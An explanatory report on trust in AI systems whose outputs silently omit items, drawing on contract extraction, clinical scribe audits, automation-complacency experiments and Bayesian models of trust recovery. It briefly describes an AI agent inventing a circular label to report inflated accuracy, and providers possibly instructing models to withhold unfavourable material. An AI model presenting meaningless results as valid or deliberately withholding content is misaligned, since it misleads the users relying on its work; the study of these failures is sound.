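# How Users' Trust Changes When They Learn That an AI System's Output Was Incomplete

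## What is a discovered omission, and what is the right amount of trust?

People now use AI systems built on language models to read long documents, for example to summarise medical records, extract terms from contracts or compile lists. Sometimes the output has an omission, meaning that it lacks something the user could reasonably expect and doesn't mark the gap. A discovered omission is one the user learns of after taking the output as complete. How far trust should fall at that point, how far it does fall and whether it recovers are questions for research on trust in automation. That field began with autopilots, ship navigation and plant control, and has recently expanded to language models.

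Suppose a lawyer gives an AI assistant a long supply contract and asks for every termination clause (any clause that lets one side end the deal). The assistant lists seven, each with the right wording and page number, but the contract has nine. The lawyer advises the client based on those seven and finds the other two a month later while looking for something else.

The assistant's recall here, the share of the items present that it found, is 78%, which is somewhat worse than good systems manage. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested five leading commercial models on 24 public contracts in which lawyers had labelled 508 items, and the models found between 86% and 90% of them. The researchers work for a company that sells a competing model. Their scoring required an exact match in wording for a few fields, such as the contract's name, so the models may have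 found some of the items counted as missed but worded them differently. *ContractEval* (2025) measures a cruder failure, in which a model answers that a contract has no related clause when it has one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in about 1% of such cases, the two GPT-4.1 variants in 7%, and one small open model in more than 30%. In *Padding to k* (2026), eight open-weight models extracting items from many kinds of text left out 17% of the true items when the request didn't specify a number, and 20% to 22% when it did.

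### Three sources of omission

The lawyer cannot tell from the list why two clauses are missing. The assistant may have processed the whole contract and missed them. It may have reached an unstated limit, such as a cap on the length of its answer. Or someone may have made it withhold them, for instance through a hidden instruction to leave out certain material.

A model can omit an item because it missed it or because it ran out of room, and a longer answer fixes only the second problem. According to *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), a model that writes a list in a single pass has no principled way to determine whether the list is complete, so it would drop items even with unlimited space. A length limit causes further omissions because the output can stop before it reaches items that the model had implicitly recognised. An item can also be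 missing because a person or a company decided to withhold it. Users may treat this as a breach of honesty (an integrity violation), whereas they would treat a miss as a lack of skill (an ability violation).

Whether something counts as an omission depends on what the user could reasonably expect. A request for "every termination clause" leaves much less room for argument than a request for a summary. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written notes of medical consultations, points out that a concise note can legitimately leave out facts that came up in the room. When two frontier models graded how much each detail mattered, their agreement had a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.66 with a written rubric, though that test used a different pair of models and a different set of details. Users and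 providers may therefore disagree about whether a summary left out anything it should have included.

### Why an omission is harder to catch than an error

If the assistant had given a notice period of 30 days where the contract has 90, the lawyer could have compared the two sentences. When the assistant leaves a clause out, the lawyer has no sentence to compare with the contract. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) makes the same point about automatic checking. The source may support every statement in a summary even though the summary lacks a decision or a condition that changes its meaning. Tools that test each statement for support will pass such a summary.

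Their own method instead changes one fact in the source and measures whether a language model then assigns the unchanged summary a lower probability, as it should if the summary contains that fact. On 80 matched pairs of summaries, this method distinguished complete summaries from incomplete ones with a score (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.64. But when the researchers allowed for the effect of rewording alone, their method's scores fell to around 0.6 and most of the advantage disappeared.

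Fox and colleagues found that the models companies use to review clinical notes detect omissions less reliably than errors. They tested eight designs of AI reviewer on pairs of notes, one flawed and one without the flaw. The reviewers scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Detection improved when the reviewer first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of the two methods that did this still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions. For the lawyer, the equivalent would be to compile an independent list of termination clauses, which is the job the assistant was supposed to take over.

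People also have more trouble spotting omissions than other flaws, at least in some settings. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one moral judgement by an AI model, along with its step-by-step reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants flagged 69% of the reasoning chains with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 16% of the flawless chains, so a missing step raised the rate by only about 24 percentage points, compared with more than 50 for the other flaws. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to spell out, and leaving out an inference is not quite the same as leaving out a clause.

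Fox and colleagues cite a contrary study, in which physicians reviewing notes with planted flaws caught omissions about as often as plain errors. They take this as a sign that missing omissions is more a problem with machine reviewers than with reviewing in general. The physicians probably caught the omissions because they knew what a note should contain, whereas the lawyer knows what a termination clause looks like but not how many this contract has.

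Omissions are the most common error in AI-written clinical notes. They made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three audits that Fox and colleagues collected. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial products and also found that omissions were the most common error. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) roughly estimates how many omissions occur in summaries of hospital records. Its detector proposed candidate omissions for 25 admissions, and at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary as clinically meaningful.

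### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust is a user's belief that a system will do what is needed when the user cannot check everything. Reliance is whether the user acts on the output, checks it, or does the work without it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose terms much later work uses, separates the two with a chain from social psychology. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The review treats trust as the attitude, one step after belief, and reliance as the behaviour. Time, workload, the effort of using the system, and the user's confidence in doing the job alone also affect the last steps. For example, a lawyer who doubts the assistant may still send its list because the deadline is in an hour.

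The right amount of trust depends on how reliable the system is, so more trust is not always better. Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust matches reliability.

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trusting the system more than its abilities justify, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust," is trusting it less than they justify. If the lawyer was certain that the list of seven was complete, that was overtrust, even if no one ever found the missing clauses.

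*Resolution* is how finely a user's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose one assistant finds 95% of clauses and another finds 65%, and a user rates their trust in them at 80 and 78 out of 100. The user's average trust is about right, but its resolution is very poor because a 30-point difference in capability produced only a 2-point difference in trust.

*Specificity* concerns what exactly a user trusts. With high functional specificity, a user trusts one function of a system and not another. In the contract study, the specialised model that Lincoln and colleagues were promoting scored 0.98 for finding the governing law and 0.89 for termination provisions, but only 0.46 for how often payments fall due, so no single level of trust fits all three. (These are F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of answers that are correct; 1 is perfect.) With high temporal specificity,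 trust also changes with the moment and the situation, for instance when the next contract is three times as long or the provider has just changed the model.

Poorly calibrated trust does harm through people's behaviour, and the standard terms for that behaviour come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, where people rely on automation they should be monitoring. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automatic navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe calibrated trust as a state with neither misuse nor disuse. This test is useful but imprecise, because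 many things besides trust affect whether somebody uses a system.

Research on alarms distinguishes a miss, where a system fails to report something it should have, from a false alarm, where it reports something that isn't there. The two missing clauses are misses. For a given system, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other, and when targets are rare, avoiding a few misses can add many false alarms. Suppose nine of a contract's 500 clauses are about termination. A setting loose enough to catch all nine, which also wrongly flags 5% of the rest, produces a list of about 34 clauses, of which 25 are false alarms. A stricter setting might list only seven clauses, all of them correct. The stricter list looks far more professional, even though it omits two termination clauses.

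Parasuraman and Riley observe that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignored how rare the target was when they set the trade-off between false alarms and misses. A designer who wants to keep users therefore has some reason to prefer misses, since users recognize a false alarm as soon as they look at it, while a miss does the designer no harm until somebody discovers it.

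### How studies measure trust and reliance

The simplest method is to ask. Most older studies used a questionnaire at the end of the session, which gives a level of trust but cannot show the drop after a particular failure. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked after every trial instead. Their 75 participants had to pick out which of two pictures they had seen earlier. They chose alone, received a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, chose again and learned whether the final answer was correct. Then they marked their trust on a line that the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. With *T*(*i*) for the rating after trial *i*, the effect of that trial is

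*T*(*i*) − *T*(*i* − 1),

which over 40 trials gives 39 adjustments per person.

Such ratings track changes in trust well, but they are awkward for measuring calibration, because someone who marks 80 on a scale ending in "I trust it completely" is not necessarily predicting that the aid will be right 80% of the time. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, avoided this problem by also asking people to estimate the system's accuracy, which can be compared directly with its actual accuracy.

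Measuring reliance requires records of behaviour. One measure is whether users accept advice. Counting how often they agree with a system is a weak way to measure this because they might have reached the same answer unaided, so some researchers count only agreement with wrong outputs. The design of Yang and colleagues is better because it records the user's choice before and after the recommendation. Another measure is whether the user looks for errors or, in the lawyer's case, opens the contract again. The bluntest measure is whether users stop using the system. In a simulated pasteurisation plant that Lee and Moray built in 1992, participants could switch each pump and the heater from automatic to manual control, and switching to manual was the evidence that they had stopped relying on the automation.

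Users' behaviour can change even when their trust ratings hardly do. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, reasoning in a confident tone led participants to flag fewer errors than reasoning in a hedged tone did (41% against 50%). Average trust was 2.70 for the confident tone and 2.56 for the hedged one on a scale from 1 to 7, so a survey alone would not have revealed the change in scrutiny.

In the same experiment, average trust was 3.23 after flawless reasoning and 2.86 after reasoning with a missing step. This small difference does not measure the effect of discovering an omission, because most participants who saw the reasoning with a missing step did not notice the gap. Across all three kinds of flaw, participants who flagged an error rated their trust at 1.99, and those who missed it rated theirs at 3.12, close to the flawless case. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect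 of noticing, because the researchers did not assign who would notice, and people with less trust to begin with may have looked harder.

Most experiments on lost trust study errors in general, and few study discovered omissions. Yang and colleagues studied wrong recommendations that became apparent within seconds. Honeycutt and colleagues used a face detector that made roughly equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and participants judged each image immediately. Park and colleagues did test omissions, but they didn't tell participants afterwards what had been missing. An experiment on adaptive cruise control comes closer to the lawyer's situation, because drivers encountered limits that the system's description had left out. None of the first three studies included a delay like the lawyer's month between relying on the list and finding the gap.

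## Why do people trust output that only looks complete?

The list of seven clauses looked as finished as a complete list would have, until the lawyer found the two that were missing. Users have very little to check when output is incomplete, and they have less reason to look for omissions when the system usually works.

### Nothing on the page to check

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a recorded medical conversation. Stephanie, 49, has felt tired and dizzy for a couple of months, and GPT-4 wrote up her history from the transcript. The history is fluent and looks thorough. It covers her heart failure, kidney stones and blocked nose, and even notes that she doesn't have symptoms such as dark stools and heavy menstrual bleeding. But it leaves out her low haemoglobin, which could well explain her tiredness.

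Checking each sentence of the history against the transcript wouldn't reveal the missing blood result. The detail probably makes the omission harder to suspect, because readers wouldn't expect a history that mentions the absence of dark stools to leave out a blood result. GPT-4 also left out that Stephanie had travelled to Vermont and eaten two cheeseburgers. Most doctors wouldn't want either fact in the note, though Schumacher and colleagues point out that the trip could be critical if someone suspected Lyme disease.

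*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' reliance on AI, concludes that the only way to find an omission in a legal draft is to redo the work. It contrasts drafting with technology-assisted review, in which software sorts a fixed set of documents into relevant and irrelevant ones. Because the set is fixed, a firm can measure what share of the relevant documents the software found, but nobody has an equivalent list of everything a legal brief should have cited.

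The contract falls in between. It is a closed document, so the lawyer could check a random sample of its clauses for termination clauses that aren't on the list. But if the contract has 500 clauses and two termination clauses are missing from the list, a sample of 50 has only a 19% chance of including at least one of them, so a spot check that finds nothing is weak evidence that the list is complete.

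Software could in principle do the rereading, but current detectors are limited. Karkehabadi and colleagues' method tests whether a summary reflects one particular fact, which somebody has to choose in advance. It could help a lawyer check whether a summary covers the notice period, but not find out what else is missing. It also worked better for quantities than for the reasons behind decisions, scoring 0.89 and 0.72 respectively when each test altered a single fact, although each score comes from fewer than 25 pairs of summaries.

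To find missing facts by itself, a detector has to identify which parts of the source matter and then check whether the summary covers them. Lin and colleagues trained a model on past hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record doctors would carry over into their own summaries. A language model then checked the 100 highest-ranked sentences against the AI-written summary. Clinicians confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary among the detector's ten highest-ranked candidates, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline in which a language model also judged importance. Because the clinicians reviewed only the candidates, these figures don't show how many omissions the detector missed.

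In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) set a limit on the share of omissions their detector could leave unflagged. The detector found about 90% of omissions, but on long hospital records and biomedical articles it did so by sending readers back to between 62% and 72% of the source sentences, which leaves them little benefit from having a summary.

### How often omissions occur and how often readers notice

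Researchers have measured omissions more thoroughly in clinical documents than in most other uses, but the rates they report differ greatly because they count different things. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from a consultation. Of the 565 notes, 15.4% had a verified omission and 31.3% had a verified failure of some kind.

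A second figure comes from a 2024 pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of their own drafts. According to the census by Fox and colleagues, 18% of the rated notes had accidental omissions. Other published figures range from 3.45%, the share of sentences in consultation transcripts that AI notes left out, to 47%, the share of GPT-4's emergency department summaries that contained an omission. The same system could easily produce both numbers, because one missing sentence is enough for a long document to count as incomplete.

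The standard of review matters at least as much. In the census, AI reviewers had to reject any suspected failure if they could defend rejecting it. When the researchers gave one of these models a lenient instruction instead, the share of suspected failures it confirmed in a sample of notes rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The strict count probably leaves out real failures. A physician reviewed nine suspected failures that the AI reviewers had rejected and judged all of them genuine, though the researchers had picked these from the more important rejections, so they aren't typical. Even so, 15.4% is better read as the rate under a demanding standard than as a definitive rate.

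Readers can miss many omissions even when they are looking for them. Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians complete 75 reviews, each time checking a summary against its source and highlighting important content that the summary lacked. The clinicians spent about 11 minutes on each review. In the 38 reviews without help from the detector, they found 50.4% of the omissions. With the detector's flags, they highlighted 60.3% themselves, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

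GPT-5 produced the answer key for that test, and some of the content counted as missed may be content the clinicians didn't think belonged in the summary. When two clinicians separately marked omissions in a sample of documents, their agreement (F1) was 0.85 for hospital summaries and 0.72 for consultation notes. Even so, the clinicians in the test knew they were looking for gaps and found only about half.

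Doctors who are simply reviewing a draft probably find fewer. In the planted-flaw study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the plain errors. Human review can work much better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

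Users who often miss omissions can trust a system too much even if they reason sensibly from experience. Suppose 15 of every 100 notes lack something important and a physician notices between a quarter and a half of those. The physician will find four to eight incomplete notes and assume the other 92 to 96 are complete, when only 85 are. These rates come from different studies, so the example is only a rough guide. A careful physician would allow for undetected omissions, but that requires knowing their own detection rate, and experience doesn't reveal the omissions they miss.

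### Steady performance and inattention

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability calls for. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. In a simplified flight simulation, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Occasionally the routine missed a malfunction, and the participant was supposed to notice and fix it. The routine failed by doing nothing, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to omissions.

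For some participants, an automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the variable routine caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for participants with the constant routine, a gap that opened after about 20 minutes. The variable routine averaged about 72%, midway between the two constant levels, so average reliability doesn't explain the gap. People seem to have stopped checking once the routine's behaviour became predictable.

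In a second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, participants detected the failures very well, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So people can monitor steady automation, but they do it less when something else needs their attention.

This may be reasonable. Time spent on the gauges is time away from steering, and if an aid rarely fails, it makes sense to check it rarely. Whether 33% is too low depends on how much harm a missed malfunction does compared with worse steering. Similarly, for a lawyer using an AI assistant, rereading the whole contract might be a poor use of time for a routine renewal but well worth it before a lawsuit.

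This defence of inattention assumes that users know roughly how often the system fails. Language models make this harder to judge because their prose is about equally fluent whether or not the content is complete. Quality may therefore look constant to a user even when coverage varies from one document to the next. People also tend to hand work to AI because they have other things to do, which is the condition in which complacency appeared. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) describes the same process in medicine. When notes look "good enough," clinicians under time pressure can review them less closely, and the errors they miss spread as clinicians copy text from one note to the next. This is plausible, but the paper reports no measured rate of complacency.

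Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who study decision aids, use the term *error of omission* for a user's failure to act because the aid gave no prompt. Omissions in a system's output often lead to this kind of user error. For example, an assistant leaves out a termination clause, and the lawyer then fails to advise the client about it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people notice events that an automated aid misses. Students performed a simulated flight task, some with an aid that announced events needing a response and some without it. Both groups could see the gauges. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students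 who faced the same events without it.

The students with the aid had all the information they needed and had been told which source to believe if the two differed. But when the aid was silent, there was no visible conflict between the sources, and many students seem to have taken the silence to mean that nothing was happening. Similarly, the lawyer had the full contract, but nothing in the list suggested a reason to open it.

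### What people infer from silence

Sometimes information is missing because somebody chose to hold it back. Economic theory predicts that this shouldn't work for long, because the audience will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the prediction in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*

In one experiment, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, while senders earned more for higher guesses, whatever the true number was.

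If every sender stayed silent, the receiver's best guess would be the average, 3, because all five numbers are equally likely. A sender with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by revealing it. Once they do, silence means 1, 2 or 3, and the best guess falls to 2, so a sender with a 3 should also reveal it. Silence then means 1 or 2, and the best guess falls to 1.5, so a sender with a 2 should reveal it as well. Only senders with a 1 have no reason to speak, and a receiver who follows this argument should treat silence as a 1.

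In the game, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld less favourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough and guessed too high when the sender said nothing, which benefited the sender. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more.

The receivers were too trusting without repeated feedback, but became more sceptical when they regularly learned the true number. Someone reading an AI summary rarely gets such feedback, since finding out what the summary left out usually means reading the source.

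The argument applies only to deliberate silence. If a model misses a clause by accident, the clause may be no worse for the client than the ones it found, so silence should lower the lawyer's confidence only by as much as the model's miss rate warrants. A provider that instructs a model to leave out unfavourable material is much closer to the sender in the experiment. Users can't tell the two kinds of silence apart, and these experiments suggest that many people would be too trusting even if they knew someone had a motive to withhold information, since the receivers knew exactly how the senders earned their money.

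### Confidence in delegated work

These older experiments used simulated cockpits and number games. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use a current AI agent for a realistic task. The participants, who included designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company and to present it in a notebook with code, results and explanation.

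The task's data didn't record who had left, as the instructions stated. Left to itself, the agent would still invent a substitute label from some of the columns and then "predict" that label from the same columns. The resulting accuracy of 90% or more doesn't show how well the agent can predict who will leave.

Before the task, participants answered four questions about how much they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were delegating such work to it. Those with higher scores were afterwards more confident in the result (rank correlation rho = 0.68, where 1 means an identical ranking), more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied with the AI (0.53). But the scores did not correlate significantly with how complete or valid the graders found the notebooks.

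The study is reasonable evidence that people who like delegating feel surer of the result, but much weaker evidence that their work is no better. With 20 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.45 doesn't reach significance, so a moderate relationship between trust and quality could have gone undetected. Trust and confidence were also both self-reported, and some people may simply give higher ratings to everything. All the participants came from one company and did one task with one agent, and Ma and colleagues describe the findings as a source of hypotheses.

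Fifteen of the notebooks contained a trained model, and 11 of those had the circular flaw. None of the 11 participants who made them noticed it, including four the researchers classed as experts. One designer produced a notebook with every required part but scored zero on questions about how the model worked. The designer had sent the agent only two prompts, first pasting in the task and asking for a plan, then asking whether the prototype included all the requirements. That kind of check can confirm that each section exists, but it won't reveal that the central result is meaningless.

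The circular label is an error, so it shows only indirectly how people deal with omissions. Another part of the study gives more direct evidence. Participants reviewed a prepared notebook without AI, and the researchers counted which of its planted flaws they raised. In one case, the text described a mistaken decision to exclude certain people from the analysis, and 70% of participants objected. In another, the notebook reported correlations of around −0.005, practically zero, but explained what a negative correlation would mean instead of stating the obvious conclusion that there was no relationship. Nobody noticed that the conclusion was missing. Trust in an AI agent is unlikely to be the reason, since participants had no agent in this part. The notebook gave a plausible interpretation in place of the finding, and participants could see the problem only by comparing the text with the numbers.

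## How far should trust fall when one omission comes to light?

The lawyer who found two termination clauses missing knows that one list was incomplete. What this implies about the assistant's other lists depends on what the lawyer believed beforehand and how easy such omissions are to discover. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, combines these two factors and gives a benchmark to compare with people's actual reactions. The starting numbers below are illustrative.

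### The effect of one discovery

Suppose the lawyer thinks the assistant is either "nearly complete," leaving something out of 1 output in 100, or "patchy," leaving something out of 20 in 100. After some experience with it, the lawyer puts the probability of "nearly complete" at 95% and "patchy" at 5%. When an output has an omission, the lawyer finds it one time in four, which is roughly the low end of physicians' detection rates in the planted-flaw study.

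With a nearly complete assistant, the lawyer would discover an omission in 0.25% of outputs (a quarter of 1%). With a patchy one, it would be 5% (a quarter of 20%). A discovery is therefore 20 times as likely if the assistant is patchy, and Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by that ratio:

(5 / 95) × (5% / 0.25%) = 20 / 19.

Odds of 20 to 19 are a probability of about 51%, so discovering one omission changes "patchy" from very unlikely to about as likely as not.

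The expected omission rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by the probability the lawyer gives each. Before the discovery it was 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%. Afterwards it is 0.49 × 1% + 0.51 × 20%, or about 11%. A lawyer who expects five times as many omissions after finding one incomplete list is reasoning correctly from these starting beliefs.

If omissions are equally easy to find in both kinds of assistant, the detection rate cancels out of this step. The ratio would be 20 whether the lawyer found every omission or only one in a hundred.

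### What clean outputs are worth

The detection rate matters a great deal for outputs in which the lawyer finds nothing. That happens 99.75% of the time with a nearly complete assistant and 95% of the time with a patchy one, so each such output favours "nearly complete" by only 1.05 to 1. To undo the discovery, the lawyer needs enough of them to outweigh a factor of 20:

ln 20 / ln 1.05 ≈ 61.4, so 62 outputs.

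If the lawyer found every omission, a clean output would be more informative. It would occur 99% of the time with one assistant and 80% with the other, a ratio of about 1.24 to 1, and 15 clean outputs would suffice. If the lawyer found only half of the omissions, it would take 30, and if only one in ten, more than 150. It can therefore be sensible for trust to drop sharply after an omission and return slowly, because one omission is much stronger evidence than one clean output.

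Even people who read every line miss errors. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on human error in spreadsheet work, reports that individual inspectors who look at every formula find 50% to 60% of planted errors. For a careful reader, 30 outputs is probably closer to the truth than 15, and many users read less carefully.

### Past outputs count for less

The discovery also changes what the lawyer should think of earlier work. Suppose the lawyer had checked 20 earlier lists and found no omissions, and that the 95% confidence already takes those lists into account. A list that passes inspection still has about a 0.75% chance of containing an omission if the assistant is nearly complete, and about a 16% chance if it is patchy. The lawyer should have expected 0.3 of the 20 lists to be incomplete before the discovery and should expect 1.7 after it, even though nobody has rechecked them.

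One survey respondent went further and came to doubt all past answers. Each old list still has a better than 90% chance of being complete, so the calculation doesn't support doubting everything equally. But the lawyer does have reason to recheck the lists that important advice depended on.

Users who had taken "nothing found" to mean "nothing missing" need a second correction. If a lawyer began with a 12% belief in "patchy" and then counted all 20 lists as complete, each list would favour "nearly complete" by 1.24 to 1. Together they would favour it by about 71 to 1, reducing the belief in "patchy" to 0.2%. With a detection rate of one in four, the same 20 lists favour "nearly complete" by only 2.7 to 1, which leaves "patchy" at 5%.

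The lawyer then finds the missing clauses by accident, a month late. If the lawyer only adds this discovery to the old tally, the probability of "patchy" is 4%. If the lawyer also realises that ordinary use hadn't been catching omissions, and reworks the old tally accordingly, it is 51%. Most of the justified fall in trust comes from this reworking. This is one reason a late, accidental discovery can warrant a larger loss of trust than a mistake the user catches at once, since an immediate catch is at least evidence that the user's checks work.

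### How many more are there?

Users often have no idea how frequently a system omits things, so they cannot write down two rates to compare. They can still reason from the detection rate. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, start from a simple model in which a searcher has the same chance of finding each item. If that chance is *d*, the searcher finds a share *d* of the total on average, so each omission found points to about 1/*d* omissions altogether. The number still unfound is then

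1/*d* − 1 = (1 − *d*)/*d*.

With *d* at one quarter, each omission found suggests three more that the user hasn't found. At one in ten it suggests nine.

An estimate from a single discovery is very rough. A user who detects one in four omissions would find exactly one 42% of the time if there were four in total, 25% of the time if there were one, and 19% of the time if there were ten. The user should therefore adjust the estimate up or down based on how often such systems usually fail. The lawyer with 20 earlier lists expected 1.7 incomplete ones, fewer than three, because the lawyer still thought it quite possible that omissions were rare.

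The estimate also needs a value for *d*, which users rarely know. A second reader can help estimate it. The mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975 that if two proofreaders find *a* and *b* errors, and *c* of these are the same, the total is about *ab*/*c*. Klazar proved in *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) that this is usually a good approximation when the readers work independently and the text has many errors. Suppose two colleagues recheck a large batch of old outputs and each find 12 omissions, with three in common. The total is then about 12 × 12 / 3 = 48, so each colleague found about a quarter of the omissions, and about 27 were missed by both.

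Three shared finds give only weak support for that figure. Webster and Kemp calculate an exact average total for searches that stop at a preset number of finds, assuming that every total was equally likely beforehand. With these counts, their formula gives 100 unfound omissions instead of 27, because very large totals remain possible and pull the average up.

Another problem is that Pólya's formula assumes every omission is equally easy to find. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) describes 14 errors of varying complexity, of which three had detection rates below 10% and half had rates below 40%. Suppose that 24 of the 48 omissions are fairly visible and the other 24 are practically invisible. Each colleague again finds 12, half of the visible ones, but they now have about six in common. The formula then gives a total of 24, which leaves out the invisible half.

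Rereading doesn't solve this, because each pass mostly removes the easy cases. In *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, Tierney (1983) gives an example in which a reader catches 90% of misprints on average, but some are harder to see than others. After four readings, the expected number of remaining misprints was 22 times what it would be if all misprints were equally easy to catch. Tierney recommends sorting errors into types with similar detection rates and keeping a separate count for each. The lawyer might count missing clauses under the heading "Termination" separately from those buried in a payment schedule.

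A provider with many user reports can use another method that doesn't require *d*. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) uses a sample of users' encounters with defects. The number of defects that appear only once, divided by the sample size, gives a slightly cautious estimate of how often users encounter a defect absent from the sample. If ten kinds of omission appeared only once in 200 reports, about 5% of further encounters would involve a new kind. This works for crashes and other failures that users notice, but the estimate would be too low for omissions that nobody notices, because they never enter the sample.

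### When omissions cluster

So far we have assumed that the assistant is equally reliable at everything. The lawyer might instead suspect that it struggles with one kind of request, such as very long contracts, and handles the rest well.

Suppose the lawyer still gives 95% to "nearly complete" but splits the other 5% between two weaker kinds of assistant. The lawyer gives 4.5% to "clustered", meaning an assistant with omissions in 20% of its outputs on long contracts and 1% of everything else, and 0.5% to "patchy everywhere". The lawyer then discovers the missing clauses in a long contract. This discovery is 20 times as likely with either weaker kind as with a nearly complete assistant, so "clustered" rises to about 46% and "patchy everywhere" to about 5%.

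The expected omission rate rises from 2% to 11% for long contracts, as it did with two hypotheses, and from 1.1% to 2.0% for everything else. The lawyer should become much more careful with long contracts and hardly change how they use the assistant for short letters. If the lawyer had split the 5% evenly, though, the rate elsewhere would have risen from 1.5% to 5.9%. The loss of trust should therefore spread further when a general fault was more plausible to begin with.

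Good work on short letters also doesn't show whether the assistant is nearly complete or clustered, because both kinds leave something out of 1% of short letters. A hundred flawless letters would make a general fault less likely but barely change the doubt about long contracts, which can only be resolved by checking the assistant's work on more of them.

Omissions cluster in practice. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) compared 12 models' summaries of 100 civil rights cases with summaries by legal experts. The models did well on simple items such as the filing date, but often left out rarer ones such as settlements and related cases. They also did worse on longer case files. When models extracted the items from the documents chunk by chunk, recall was 28 percentage points higher on average than in the top models' summaries, so models could find much of the missing information. The models date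 from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have different weaknesses.

Guessing where those weak spots are is hard because a rule from one task may not carry over to another. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1 worked with lists of US presidents and dropped at least one name in 42 of 200 trials, but never from a list of ten or fewer. Length made little difference in *ListQA* (2026), where models answered from memory and scores on lists of four to eight items were typically only 1 to 3 percentage points below those on lists of three. Questions that asked for several details about each item caused much more trouble. The two results don't conflict, since the lists in *ListQA* were fairly short.

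People seem to generalise selectively. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked participants how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and asked again. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their prediction. The researchers note that this could follow from Bayes' rule if people have beliefs about which abilities go together.

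Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found more carry-over. Their 240 participants used a simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, where it was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. Participants who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the assistant started the next with 3 to 4 points more. The researchers treat a full reset between tasks as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict. Participants used the same assistant throughout, and anyone who thinks it could have a general fault or strength should let its performance on one task affect their confidence in the next.

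### How much depends on the starting beliefs

The 5% starting belief in "patchy" was arbitrary, and other values give quite different results.

| "Patchy" before | "Patchy" after | Expected omission rate before | Expected omission rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 51% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 83% | 4.8% | 16.8% |

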